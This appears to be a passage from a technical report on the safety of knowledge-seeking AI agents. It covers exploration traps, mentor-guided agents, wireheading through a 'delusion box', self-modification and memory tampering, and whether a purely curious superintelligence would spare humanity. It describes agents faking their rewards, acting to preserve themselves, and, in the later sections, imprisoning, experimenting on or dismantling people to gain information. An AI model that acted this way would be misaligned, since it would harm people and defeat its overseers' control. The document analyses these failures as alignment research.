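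The proof covers plans of several steps by induction on their length, starting with one-step plans. An agent that carries out all but the last step of a plan infinitely often keeps reaching a point where one more action would bring the maximum reward. It must therefore carry out every plan infinitely often. If each attempt causes the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the chance of avoiding it through $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which tends to 0.

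The paper calls an agent "incapacitated" when its destruction has become inaccessible, because an agent in the real world could lose every means of destroying itself only by losing most of its abilities. Even a pen can be dangerous. The paper notes that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had such means. The definition also covers dangers that fade. Suppose the first jump from a cliff is fatal with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, the third with probability 1/16, and so on. An agent that jumps forever has a 50% chance of surviving every jump. If it survives, its destruction has become inaccessible by the formal definition, though it has lost none of its abilities.

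### How slowly the danger can act

Suppose an agent tries a risky action with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and each try is fatal with probability 0.01. Its chance of surviving the first $T$ steps is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\frac{0.01}{t}\Big)\;\approx\;T^{-0.01}$$

The agent has about a 0.87 chance of surviving its first million steps, and if it survives, it makes about 14 tries on average in that time. If it had taken one step per second since the beginning of the universe, its chance of having survived would be about 0.66. The chance of survival tends to 0, but it falls to one half only after about $10^{30}$ steps and to one tenth after about $10^{100}$.

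The criterion of optimality is almost insensitive to this danger. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent at age one million has about a 0.000005 chance of making a fatal try within the effective horizon of 459 steps. The risk therefore barely lowers the agent's value before the accident, and afterwards the agent's value equals the optimal value.

An agent that instead tried the action with probability $1/t^2$ would survive forever with probability 0.98. But it would try the action only finitely many times, so it would miss a reward that required one more try.

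The theorem does not specify when such an end would come, so a real machine might not meet it within its working life. But the theorem does show that an agent cannot have both the guarantee and lasting safety in an environment where danger persists.

### Which agents the theorem covers

The theorem applies to agents that must be optimal in every computable environment, so they cannot rule out that the next risky action will lead to very high reward. A designer could spare the agent from testing this possibility by excluding the environments where it holds, but would need to know which actions are dangerous. Exploring by information gain, as Inq does, does not solve the problem, because even KL-KSA, which seeks only information, avoids a trap only if it already knows what the trap contains.

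Letting the agent fall slightly short of the optimal value forever does not help much either. For example, the same proof works for an agent that only has to come within 0.05 of the optimal value, provided its value in the true environment stays below 0.95 by some margin.

The theorem does not apply to AIXI, which is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. *Curiosity Killed* describes this behaviour as reasonable given the theorem. As a child, one of its authors wondered whether jumping from a great enough height would make it possible to fly, but never tried it, even though that meant possibly missing out. But AIXI is not reliably cautious. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) notes that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or is drawn into them.

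### Assuming that every mistake is reversible

Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, which here means that the agent can get from any state to any other. Another common approach returns the agent to its starting point at regular intervals. In either case, the agent can try everything and recover from its mistakes.

*Curiosity Killed* objects that this assumption fails differently from most simplifications. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often works almost as well with another, but one designed for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them, because its designers assumed catastrophe could not happen. Kosoy adds that algorithms with good guarantees for sufficiently general trap-free environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

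In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues treat asymptotic optimality as a less obvious form of the assumption that mistakes can be undone, because it disregards past errors, even though driving well after a crash does not undo the crash. The assumption is still appropriate where the environment can actually be reset, as in a simulator or a board game.

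### Leaving exploration to a mentor

*Curiosity Killed* proposes an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It normally maximizes expected reward under its Bayes mixture, as AIXI does, but at some steps it lets a mentor choose the action. The mentor may be a person or an existing program, and doesn't have to be an expert at the task.

Mentee decides when to defer much as Inq decides when to explore. It considers periods of mentorship of every length and is more likely to defer the more information it expects from them. It keeps weights over the policies the mentor might be following as well as over environments, and information about either counts. Suppose Mentee has already learned where both roads at a fork lead, but splits its weight equally between a mentor who always turns left and one who always turns right. Watching the mentor choose once then gives it 1 bit of information.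 Mentee needs this information because it cannot calculate how much reward the mentor's policy would earn unless it can predict what the mentor would do.

Mentee has two guarantees if its horizon is bounded, its priors have finite entropy, and its two classes contain the true environment and the mentor's policy. With probability 1, its probability of deferring tends to 0, and in the long run its value is at least as high as the mentor's. Either guarantee would be easy to achieve alone. For example, an agent that always deferred would match the mentor exactly. The proof closely follows the one for Inq.

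In exchange, Mentee gives up optimality. Suppose the mentor always takes a road worth 0.7, while another road leads to a reward of 1 forever. If Mentee's weights make the second road look bad, it may never take that road, and would then stay 0.3 short of the optimal value.

Mentee is also not safe overall. Suppose it gives weight 0.9 to the second road leading to a reward of 1 forever, and weight 0.1 to the road destroying it, which gives a reward of 0. The expected value is 0.9, which is more than 0.7, so Mentee takes the road without needing to ask and accepts a 10% chance of destruction. According to the paper, only Mentee's exploration is safe, and poor generalization could still destroy it while it pursues reward.

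A mentor could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions. *Curiosity Killed* favours that arrangement when the mentor can recognize the danger. But some dangerous sequences of actions are so complex that a person would never carry them out and might not recognize them when the agent did. Mentee requires only that the mentor's own behaviour be safe.

### The test with traps

The experiment used the gridworld software from the earlier tests, with a 10 by 10 grid. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each tile had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more reward, averaged over 20 runs, than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

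Inq and BayesExp did badly because they explored until they fell into traps, as the theorem suggests they would. Mentee did well partly because of its mentor and partly because of its prior. All the agents started out believing that each tile was equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. A trap loses the agent 30 points per step, while a dispenser gives only 0.75 per step on average, so an agent that maximizes expected reward under this prior has a strong reason to avoid unvisited tiles. Mentee could therefore rely on the mentor to show which tiles were safe. The test does not cover the harder case, where the agent's prior makes a dangerous place look attractive.

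### Handing over whole episodes

Mentee's rule resembles an earlier one by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. They designed their agent, BoMAI, to have no reason to seek power in the outside world. It works in a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes only the reward of the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. At the start of each episode, BoMAI hands control to a human mentor for the whole episode with probability $p = \min\{1, \eta\,\mathrm{IG}\}$, where $\mathrm{IG}$ is the information it expects to gain from doing so.

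This simpler rule gives a much tighter bound on exploration than Inq's. BoMAI's expected information gain from each episode is at least $p \times \mathrm{IG}$, which is at least $p^2/\eta$. The total expected gain cannot exceed the entropy of its priors, so the sum of $p^2$ over all episodes is finite in expectation. With 10 bits of entropy and $\eta = 1$, the expected number of episodes with $p \geq 0.1$ is at most 1,000 under the mixture. For Inq's ten-step expeditions, the proof bounds only the sum of $\rho^{11}$, because Inq never commits to an expedition. BoMAI can commit because an episode under the mentor's control earns what the mentor would earn, which is all its guarantee requires.

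Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe asking for help as a way to sidestep the problem of safe exploration. Their agent, BoMAI, uses information gain only to decide when to ask. Like Mentee, it has no general guarantee that its own reward-seeking actions will avoid traps.

### Making the agent itself cautious

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, addressed this gap by changing how the agent pursues reward. Their agent considers just enough of its most probable environments for their combined weight to exceed a fraction $\beta$, and then maximizes its expected reward in the worst of them. In the example with two roads, the favourable environment has weight 0.9, so an agent with $\beta = 0.95$ must also consider the one where the second road is fatal, and it keeps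 to the mentor's road. With $\beta = 0.85$, it would consider only the favourable environment and take the second road.

A pessimistic agent would hardly explore by itself, so it too defers to a mentor. It samples an environment and a mentor policy from its posterior, and defers if the mentor's value in that environment exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while its probability of deferring tends to 0. They also proved that, for any event in a chosen complexity class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if the designer has not specified the event.

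Ebtekar and Cohen simplified this approach. In their agent's model, rewards can be as low as $-L$, while the actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent has learned to expect rewards in that range, it can gain only a little from a new action but could lose a great deal. Suppose familiar behaviour is worth 0.7 and $L$ is 1,000. The agent then rejects a new action that could yield a reward of 1 forever if the agent sees more than about a 0.03% chance of getting −1,000 forever instead. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value drops to −1 or below.

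A simplicity prior always gives some weight to such fears, because a short program can describe a world where the reward becomes $-L$ as soon as some simple event first happens. If a $K$-bit program can recognize an event and $L$ is at least a constant times $2^K$, the agent's reward-seeking policy will never be the first to trigger that event. Protection against more complicated events therefore requires a larger $L$, which raises the theorem's limit on the average number of such interventions. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a weight of 1/1,024 on the true environment, that limit is about 690,000 when $L$ is 1,000 and about $10^{33}$ when $L$ is $2^{100}$.

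This agent also hands control to a mentor at random, but with a probability that follows a fixed schedule instead of depending on information gain. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the schedule in the theorem, mentors act about 70% of the time after one million steps and about 4% after $10^{12}$. In return, Ebtekar and Cohen obtain a rate, showing that the agent nearly matches its best mentor on all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. It may still miss opportunities that come up very rarely, which Mentee's guarantee rules out.

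The agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it may be unable to achieve anything that requires going beyond what its mentors do. It might also build a successor without the same restraint, which the mentors might then be unable to stop. The guarantee also requires that the mentors never cause the harmful event themselves.

### Stronger guarantees in simpler worlds

In smaller classes of environments, a mentor can help an agent do well from the start, not just from wherever it ends up. Kosoy proved this for a finite number of environments, each with finitely many states that the agent can observe. As the agent becomes more patient, its average loss compared with the best policy tends to 0. The mentor must never enter a trap and must have some minimum chance of choosing the best action. The agent takes an action itself only if the mentor might take it under every hypothesis the agent still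 considers. In Kosoy's example with actions $a$ and $b$, watching the mentor once reveals which action is safe.

Plaut and colleagues removed the limit on the number of states. Their agent asks a mentor for help when its situation is too different from any in which the mentor has shown it what to do. They measure the agent's loss as the gap between its total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so the loss keeps growing if the agent falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided. Both the loss and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, but only slightly when many numbers are needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, the bound on questions in a million steps is 100,000 with two such numbers and about 530,000 with ten. The agent also needs a reliable measure of how similar two situations are, a requirement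 that Plaut and colleagues compare to the unsolved problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs.

An agent without a mentor can still be cautious, but caution can reduce its reward. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested an agent that assigns no single probability to the world being risky and prepares for both possibilities. The agent chose between two uncertain options, either of which might contain a trap. When the world was relatively safe, it lost substantially more reward than ordinary Bayesian agents.

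## Whether a knowledge-seeking agent can fake its own success

An agent can fail its designer by producing the percepts that its utility function rates highly instead of doing what the designer wanted. In the seminar report by Auer and colleagues, Orseau gives the example of an intelligent robot that people control by sending it rewards from a remote. The robot can be expected to try by all means to get hold of the remote and reward itself. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate their own brains through a wire. A knowledge-seeking agent seems to gain nothing from wireheading.

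### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau modeled the trick as a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program to the box. The world produces a percept, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. The world does not receive the program, so it cannot react to it. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as confident as necessary that the box exists. AIXI might stop exploring before it finds the box.

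The four agents being compared plan in the same way but have different utilities. The reward-maximizing agent programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing and $\bar r$ its average reward without the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$, and not using it is worth at most $1 - P(1-\bar r)$. The agent therefore uses the box once $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is 2/3 if $\bar r$ is 0.5.

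The goal-seeking agent gets utility only once, when its percepts show that it has reached its goal, and this utility halves with each step of delay. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to reach the goal in the world, but only three faked percepts to make it seem reached. The agent then uses the box if $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%.

The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each percept it predicts correctly. It makes roughly $\log_2(1/w)$ errors while learning something its prior gave weight $w$. Suppose all the worlds with a box have a combined weight of 1/8, while the true world has a weight of $2^{-1000}$. The agent makes about three errors before it is convinced that there is a box, but may make a thousand before it learns the rest of the world. It programs the box to print zeros long before it has learned the rest, and makes no errors after that.

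The knowledge-seeking agent in this comparison is Square-KSA, which assigns higher utility to less probable histories. Percepts that it writes for itself cannot bring the history's probability below 1/8, because every world with a box predicts them. Observing the world can bring the probability down towards $2^{-1000}$, so using the box would only hinder the agent.

Ring and Orseau make this argument for an agent that plans with knowledge of the true environment, and they expect the learning agent to eventually behave like it. They conclude only that the agent will not use the box "consistently", which does not rule out occasional use. They call most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, stresses that the arguments about the other three agents are not complete proofs.

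### Agents that can rewrite or lose their programs

Orseau told Muehlhauser that even in the usual framework, an agent can foresee that a falling anvil would destroy its sensors and limbs. But in that framework, the program that chooses the agent's actions is outside the world, so nothing in the world can damage it.

*Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) studies agents that can replace their own programs. Such an agent can die in the sense that it turns itself into something that no longer pursues its utility. In the *Simpleton Gambit*, a related thought experiment described on the discussion forum LessWrong, an agent can get an extremely high reward by making itself unable to do anything afterwards except a default action. An agent that maximizes utility accepts, and loses badly if it was mistaken about the offer.

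A knowledge-seeker might also accept if the offer gave it enough information, though this is analysis, not a published result. The agent's utility depends on its history, and a program that always takes the same action still receives percepts. Suppose the reduced agent would be shown 3 bits of new information on a screen at every step, while the intact agent could find far less on its own. Accepting would then have higher utility, even though the reduced agent could not understand what the screen shows. The information would be real, so the agent would not be faking its success, but its designer might not want this kind of success.

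Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's program. The reward-maximizing agent can get the highest reward from the box for as long as its program is intact, so the only remaining threat to its reward is losing that program. They argue that, in a simplified case, it acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The prediction-seeking agent also wants to survive, but it has to watch the world to notice threats, which means making prediction errors.

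The knowledge-seeker also protects its program, because it needs the program to choose informative actions. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make it "somewhat more timorous", but not to turn it into a survival agent. Their argument uses a simpler agent that gets utility from each percept it fails to predict. That agent must find something surprising as well as stay intact.

Survival agents and knowledge-seeking agents can behave differently in an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Ring and Orseau argue that a survival agent eventually stops taking this action, so it never finds out if the consequences later change. A knowledge-seeking agent would lose one step of learning by taking the action, but the chance of a discovery could outweigh that loss.

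The agent might also replace its goal with an easier one. Hibbard proved that an agent will not do this if it discounts geometrically, the environment cannot read or change the agent's program, and the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. Such an agent judges the change by its current utility function, under which pursuing another goal is no improvement. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) concluded more generally that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a modification and judges them by its current utility function.

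### Why self-written percepts teach nothing

In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau gave a general reason for the knowledge-seeker's behaviour. The agent already knows any percept it writes for itself, so it gains no knowledge by faking percepts. A reward-maximizer, however, values a reward equally no matter who causes it.

The second premise holds exactly for KL-KSA, because the expected information gain is 0 when every environment the agent considers possible assigns probability 1 to the same percept. The first premise is less simple because a program in the box can mix the agent's own material with real percepts. The following analysis covers that case too.

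If the agent knows how the box works, then for any plan that uses the box, another plan takes the same actions in the world but leaves the percepts unaltered. The agent could run the box's program on those percepts itself, so at every step it knows at least as much as it would have under the first plan. Altering the percepts therefore never increases KL-KSA's expected gain.

The table shows this for the lamp that is bright or dim with equal probability, with Shannon-KSA's expected utility for comparison.

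| Program in the box | Shannon-KSA (bits) | KL-KSA (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Show the lamp as it is | 1 | 0.531 |
| Always show it lit | 0 | 0 |
| Swap lit and dark | 1 | 0.531 |
| Toss a coin whenever the lamp is dark | 0.811 | 0.172 |
| Ignore the lamp and show one of four pictures at random | 2 | 0 |

KL-KSA never gains from deceiving itself, but it does not always avoid the box. It is indifferent to swapping lit and dark, since it can undo the swap. If it is unsure whether the box exists, testing it yields real information, up to 1 bit when both possibilities are equally likely. Once nothing is left to learn, all its options have the same value, and it might stay in the box forever.

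Shannon-KSA would choose the random pictures. Hibbard (2014) explains that the knowledge-seeker may resist the box only if the box's programs cannot produce all percepts with equal probability. If the box can generate random numbers, the agent chooses the program but not its output, so the first premise fails. The second premise doesn't protect the agent either, because an entropy-seeker values surprise whether or not it learns anything. Orseau conceded that staring at a detuned television forever could well count as self-delusion. This problem affects the formal entropy-seekers as well as physical versions of them, but not KL-KSA, which distinguishes noise from uncertainty about the environment.

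### Whether any other goal has this property

Orseau was "not 100% sure", but thought that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility that an agent cannot fake. Hibbard had already described two agents that count against this. Their utilities refer to variables in their learned models of the world, not to their percepts.

In one example, the agent can observe a switch that takes a new random value every four steps, and it gets a utility of 1 whenever its previous action matches the switch. If it watches the switch, it can match three values out of four and guess the other, for an average utility of 0.875. If it overwrites its percepts, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5. The agent therefore keeps watching, even though its utility doesn't measure knowledge.

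Hibbard's approach requires the designer to specify a variable that the agent will recognize in whatever model it learns. It also guards against false percepts but not against tampering with the world. If the agent could jam the switch in one position, it would match the switch every time, which would really satisfy the utility function but might not be what the designer wanted. KL-KSA gains nothing from jamming the lamp, because it learns nothing from a lamp whose setting it already knows. Orseau's claim is therefore wrong if it concerns only false percepts, but may still hold if it also covers tampering with the world.

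### Data the agent arranged but did not choose

An agent can also build or operate a device whose output it does not know in advance. Suppose KL-KSA finds a sealed deck of 52 cards, with every order equally likely. Reading the deck yields about 226 bits of information about its environment. If the agent then shuffles the cards and reads them again, it gains no more, provided the shuffle is random in every environment it considers.

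The entropy of KL-KSA's prior limits the total information it can expect to gain, whatever devices it builds. A device can help it resolve uncertainty it already had but not give it new uncertainty to resolve, so in this sense the formal agent cannot fake its own success.

KL-KSA values a bit of information about the order of a deck of cards as much as a bit about the laws of physics. It could spend a very long time examining a warehouse full of sealed decks. A designer who hoped for scientific understanding might call this a fake success, even though the agent would be learning as much as possible by its own measure. This problem would affect the formal agent as well as a physical one.

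### Surprise at one's own calculations

The formal KL-KSA has unlimited computing power, but a physical agent must rely on models that fit inside the world they describe, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) emphasizes. A physical agent can write a program without knowing what it will output. This is another objection to the first premise, and it is again this report's own analysis.

Suppose a physical agent asks a calculator for the trillionth digit of $\pi$. It cannot compute the digit itself, so it assigns each of the ten possibilities a probability of 0.1, and the answer appears to provide about 3.3 bits of information. The same is true of each later digit, so the agent can keep collecting apparent information forever. For the formal KL-KSA, however, every environment with a working calculator already predicts all the digits, so the agent can learn from them only whether the calculator works.

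How much a physical system would gain from the digits of $\pi$ depends on how it measures learning. A reward for prediction error would continue forever. A reward for better predictions would stop if the system found no pattern, though it could keep collecting the reward by memorizing each digit separately. Even if each digit counts as real mathematical knowledge, the agent learns nothing from it about which environment it is in. One small machine could also provide such knowledge without limit.

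### Memories and beliefs within reach

In the usual framework, KL-KSA's history is a perfect record that no action can change, and its weights follow from that record and its prior. But a machine stores its history and weights in physical memory, which both it and its surroundings may be able to alter. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) starts from AIXI, places more and more of the agent inside its environment, and identifies the wireheading opportunities this creates.

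Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, studied environments that edit an agent's memory. An agent can detect some forgeries by checking whether it would have taken the recorded actions. But an environment can let the record grow for a while, cut off the latest part, change the last remaining observation, and repeat this forever. The agent would have taken every action left in the record, so no agent can detect these edits.

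A clock that the environment cannot alter would reveal the missing steps, so the environment would have to fabricate a full-length past, including the actions the agent would have taken. Orseau and Ring argue that it can fool reward-seeking and prediction-seeking agents this way indefinitely, because their behaviour can become predictable. It can fool Square-KSA only finitely often. If a program could always predict Square-KSA's actions, there could be another environment that differs from the true one only after actions Square-KSA never takes. The agent would never discover the difference, which contradicts the proof that it learns its environment.

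The same reasoning seems to apply to KL-KSA. But Orseau and Ring acknowledge a gap in their argument, since an environment might turn a true record into a consistent false one without predicting any actions.

The following is an analysis of a different case, an agent that tampers with its own memory. Suppose a machine can edit its weights for the lamp, which are now 0.9 for bright and 0.1 for dim. It could reset them so that it can learn the same thing again, or it could set one weight to 1 and the other to 0. The table compares three measures of learning. The third is the expected change in the logarithm of the true environment's weight, calculated using the weights before the edit.

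| Change | Fall in entropy (bits) | KL of new weights from old (bits) | Expected change in log weight of the truth (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button and update honestly, on average | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| Reset both weights to 0.5 | −0.531 | 0.737 | −0.531 |
| Set bright to 1 | 0.469 | 0.152 | −∞ |
| Set dim to 1 | 0.469 | 3.322 | −∞ |

The three measures agree on average when the weights change only by Bayes's rule, so the choice between them doesn't affect the formal KL-KSA. It does matter for a machine that can edit its weights. Under the KL measure, such a machine gains 0.737 bits from a reset and 0.531 bits from pressing the button again, and it can repeat this cycle forever. Under the entropy measure, the cycle yields a total of 0 bits, but the machine gains 0.469 bits by editing its weights to make itself certain, even of the wrong lamp.

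The third measure penalizes all of these edits. But nobody can give it as a reward afterwards, because that would require knowing the true environment. The machine can use it only for planning, by judging each edit with the beliefs it holds before making it. This way of judging edits is close to the condition Everitt and colleagues give for harmless self-modification, applied to beliefs as well as utility.

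A system such as VIME learns from rewards after they arrive, so it does not plan in this way. If it came across a way to reset its network, it would earn reward for relearning everything, and training would make another reset more likely.

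## Would a purely curious superintelligence be safe?

KL-KSA gains nothing by deceiving itself, so it has to keep studying the real world, people included. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, has argued that an AI with this kind of goal would be good for humanity. He expects a maximally curious AI to preserve people because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. His argument is informal, but we can test each step against KL-KSA, which is precisely defined and has learning as its only goal.

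### Musk's argument and xAI's policy

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander quotes Musk's original argument that an AI trying to understand the universe would be on our side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". Musk thought building such an AI was safer than programming morality into one, which raises the question of whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained to be good might become the exact opposite.

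Musk has since kept to the idea and added to it. In November 2025, according to The Singju Post's transcript, he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that the three most important things for AI are truth, beauty and curiosity. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued more fully that nobody can understand the universe without existing, so an AI that aimed to understand it would want intelligence to spread and last. It would also want to know where humanity is going. Wiping people out, he said, would free enough material for only a few more robots, all much alike, and would destroy the information that humanity carries. Musk called these "only probabilities" but could think of no better goal.

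Musk puts so much weight on the AI's goal because he doesn't expect people to stay in control. In July 2026, he said in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that people will probably no longer be in charge in ten years, and that truth-seeking and curiosity matter most for safety. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) describes the interview as a turn from fear to optimism.

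Musk's confidence that a curious AI would be safe seems to vary. In October 2026, according to a Chinese transcript, TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈*, he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that a curious AI would support humanity in order to see what it becomes. He also said in that conversation that a vastly superior AI would probably not care about us, and compared our position to that of chimpanzees in the forest. In December, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) reports, he praised the different goal of maximizing the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, which he had heard at a safety conference years earlier.

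xAI's written safety policy does not rely on curiosity. In its 2025 risk framework, xAI (2025) gives its purpose as helping people to understand the universe, and then turns to malicious use and loss of control. In the framework that took effect in June 2026, xAI (2026) defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Against this it lists oversight, training against behaviours such as deception, and tests in closed-off environments. The company is thus trying to keep the control that Musk expects people to lose, and his argument matters most if it fails.

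### The case at its strongest

To an agent that wants to learn as much as possible, something is interesting if the agent cannot yet predict it but could learn to. Such an agent would soon learn all it could from a rock, and it would learn nothing from random static. It could learn much more from living things, and more still from intelligent ones. Societies also keep producing new behaviour, so the agent would have a reason to keep people around.

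KL-KSA has this preference, and it avoids some of the objections to Musk's proposal. Alexander points out that random noise is more complex than people, so an AI that valued complexity might replace people with noise. Shannon-KSA might do that, but KL-KSA would not because it learns nothing from noise.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, a critical commentary on the interview, raises another objection: an AI that wants to know where humanity will go can answer the question most easily by making sure that humanity goes nowhere. Alexander similarly imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system and destroys the solar system, since an empty one contains no unknown facts. The agents in both examples value having answers, whereas KL-KSA values gaining information. If it considers eight futures for humanity equally likely, watching which one happens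 is worth 3 bits, while ending humanity is worth 0 bits because the agent already knows what it would see afterwards.

In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau's claims for the knowledge-seeking agent are all about how well it pursues its own goal. Orseau did not claim that such agents would be safe for people. One of the claims is that the agent unifies epistemic rationality (believing what is true) with instrumental rationality (achieving one's goals). An agent that unifies the two in this way has no other goal that could protect anyone.

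For the formal agent to protect people, four things would have to be true:

- People hold a great deal of information that the agent lacks.
- The agent keeps wanting that information for as long as people exist.
- Leaving people alive and free is the best way to get it.
- No other use of the same resources would teach the agent more.

### How much people have to teach

How much information an agent can gain from people depends partly on the people and partly on how the agent models them. If every environment the agent considers treated human choices as coin tosses, it would learn nothing from watching people, however varied their lives. If it considers all computable environments, it always expects to learn something.

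A knowledge-seeking agent could get much of the information in a person without needing the person for long. A human genome has about three billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, so it holds at most about 6 billion bits. The agent could read all of it from a drop of blood. Any two people's genomes are about 99.9% the same, so the agent would learn far less from the millionth genome than from the first.

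Behaviour takes longer to learn, but the gains from observing it also shrink. Suppose a woman drinks tea or coffee each morning, choosing independently with a fixed probability, and the agent starts with equal weight on every point in a very fine grid of possible probabilities. The agent gains about 0.28 bits of information on the first morning and about 2.7 bits in total over the first hundred. The next 9,900 mornings, which take 27 years, add only about 3.3 bits. By then, one more morning adds about 0.00007 bits. Her choice is still hard to predict, but almost all the remaining uncertainty is noise.

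The agent's reason to protect people fades even if, as Musk could reply, people change and a growing civilization keeps inventing new things to learn. This follows from the agent's definition, because the theorem about KL-KSA also covers environments with inventive people, and even there the information the agent can expect from its best plan tends to 0. Musk's reply is still the best support for the idea that the agent's interest would last, and that interest could well last for a very long time, depending on the world.

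The agent is still dangerous when little remains to learn, because it follows the most informative plan even if the differences between plans are tiny. If it expects to learn a billionth of a bit more by dismantling a city than by leaving it alone, it dismantles the city, since its utility function includes no penalty for the destruction itself.

Alexander gives a less extreme example. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, healthy rats to see what would happen. Once they had found out, they went back to other experiments, such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

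### Watching people or experimenting on them

Musk describes an AI that watches humanity develop. Watching cannot answer every question, which is why scientists also run experiments. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two explanations of why solitary people are often ill: either isolation causes the illness, or a hidden trait makes people both solitary and prone to illness. Both predict exactly the same pattern among people who live as they like, so the agent could watch billions of them without learning which is right.

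If the agent instead picks someone at random and locks them away, isolation makes the probability of illness 0.9 in the first environment and leaves it at 0.1 in the second. The expected information gain is 0.531 bits, the same as from the first press of the lamp's button, while watching yields 0. KL-KSA therefore locks someone away. It would be just as willing to use volunteers, or people already isolated by chance, if they were equally informative, but it has no reason to prefer them.

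By definition, a knowledge-seeking agent prefers the more informative experiment. How often harmful experiments are more informative depends on the world, but Alexander expects they often would be. He imagines an AI that lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer as a control group, or keeps people in tanks and pokes at them.

A knowledge-seeking agent can also have reason to destroy its subject. Suppose that watching a man yields a steady 0.01 bits per step, while a brain scan that kills him yields 5 bits at once. With $\gamma = 0.99$, watching him forever is worth only 1 bit, so the agent scans him immediately. With $\gamma = 0.999$, delaying the scan by a step reduces its discounted value by only 0.005 bits, less than the 0.01 bits gained by watching, so the agent waits. It still scans him once watching yields less than 0.005 bits per step, or just before he would die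 anyway.

Curiosity could also give an agent reasons not to interfere with people. People behave differently in captivity, and a free society does things that no laboratory could reproduce. An agent that had interfered with everyone could never find out what people would have done without it. It might therefore leave a large population alone, much as a biologist keeps some plots of land untouched. Musk reminded Patel that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have set aside protected areas for them. However, such areas protect a species better than they protect individuals, and the agent would not need to leave everyone alone, just as a biologist does not need every plot to be untouched.

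The agent might not need living people. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand, work out the general principles and then study simulations, using crude ones if they took fewer resources. A simulation gives KL-KSA information about people only if the agent is unsure what real people are like and the simulation reflects them. The formal agent could calculate such a simulation's output itself, but a physical agent would have a reason to build the simulation.

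### Other uses for the same matter and energy

Musk's comparison of people with rocks leaves out most of the alternatives. Patel objected that people may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than what an AI could make out of them. Musk replied that many copies of one robot would be dull, but *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* points out that the AI could make the robots different from each other. The commentary adds that Musk keeps comparing humanity with trivial alternatives, although a maximizer looks for the best one.

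Still, his point about resources is stronger than these objections suggest. All the people alive today make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, so an agent that wanted raw material would gain almost nothing from their bodies. People also need the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but that is only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. An agent that had spread through the solar system could leave it to them with very little loss to its other research.

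While an agent is still confined to the Earth, its laboratories, computers and power stations would compete with people for land, water and energy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, information gained a thousand steps from now counts for less than a twenty-thousandth as much as information gained now, so the agent has little reason to wait until it can expand into space.

Even the distant agent spares people only while it expects to learn more from them than from other experiments that could use their share of resources. Alexander's own forecast ends with the AI taking the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator. Nobody knows whether physics, or anything else, would offer more information per joule than human society, and the definition of KL-KSA does not settle it. But because the information to be gained from any one subject runs out, people would have to remain a better subject than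 every alternative for as long as they needed the resources.

### Switches, resources and lies

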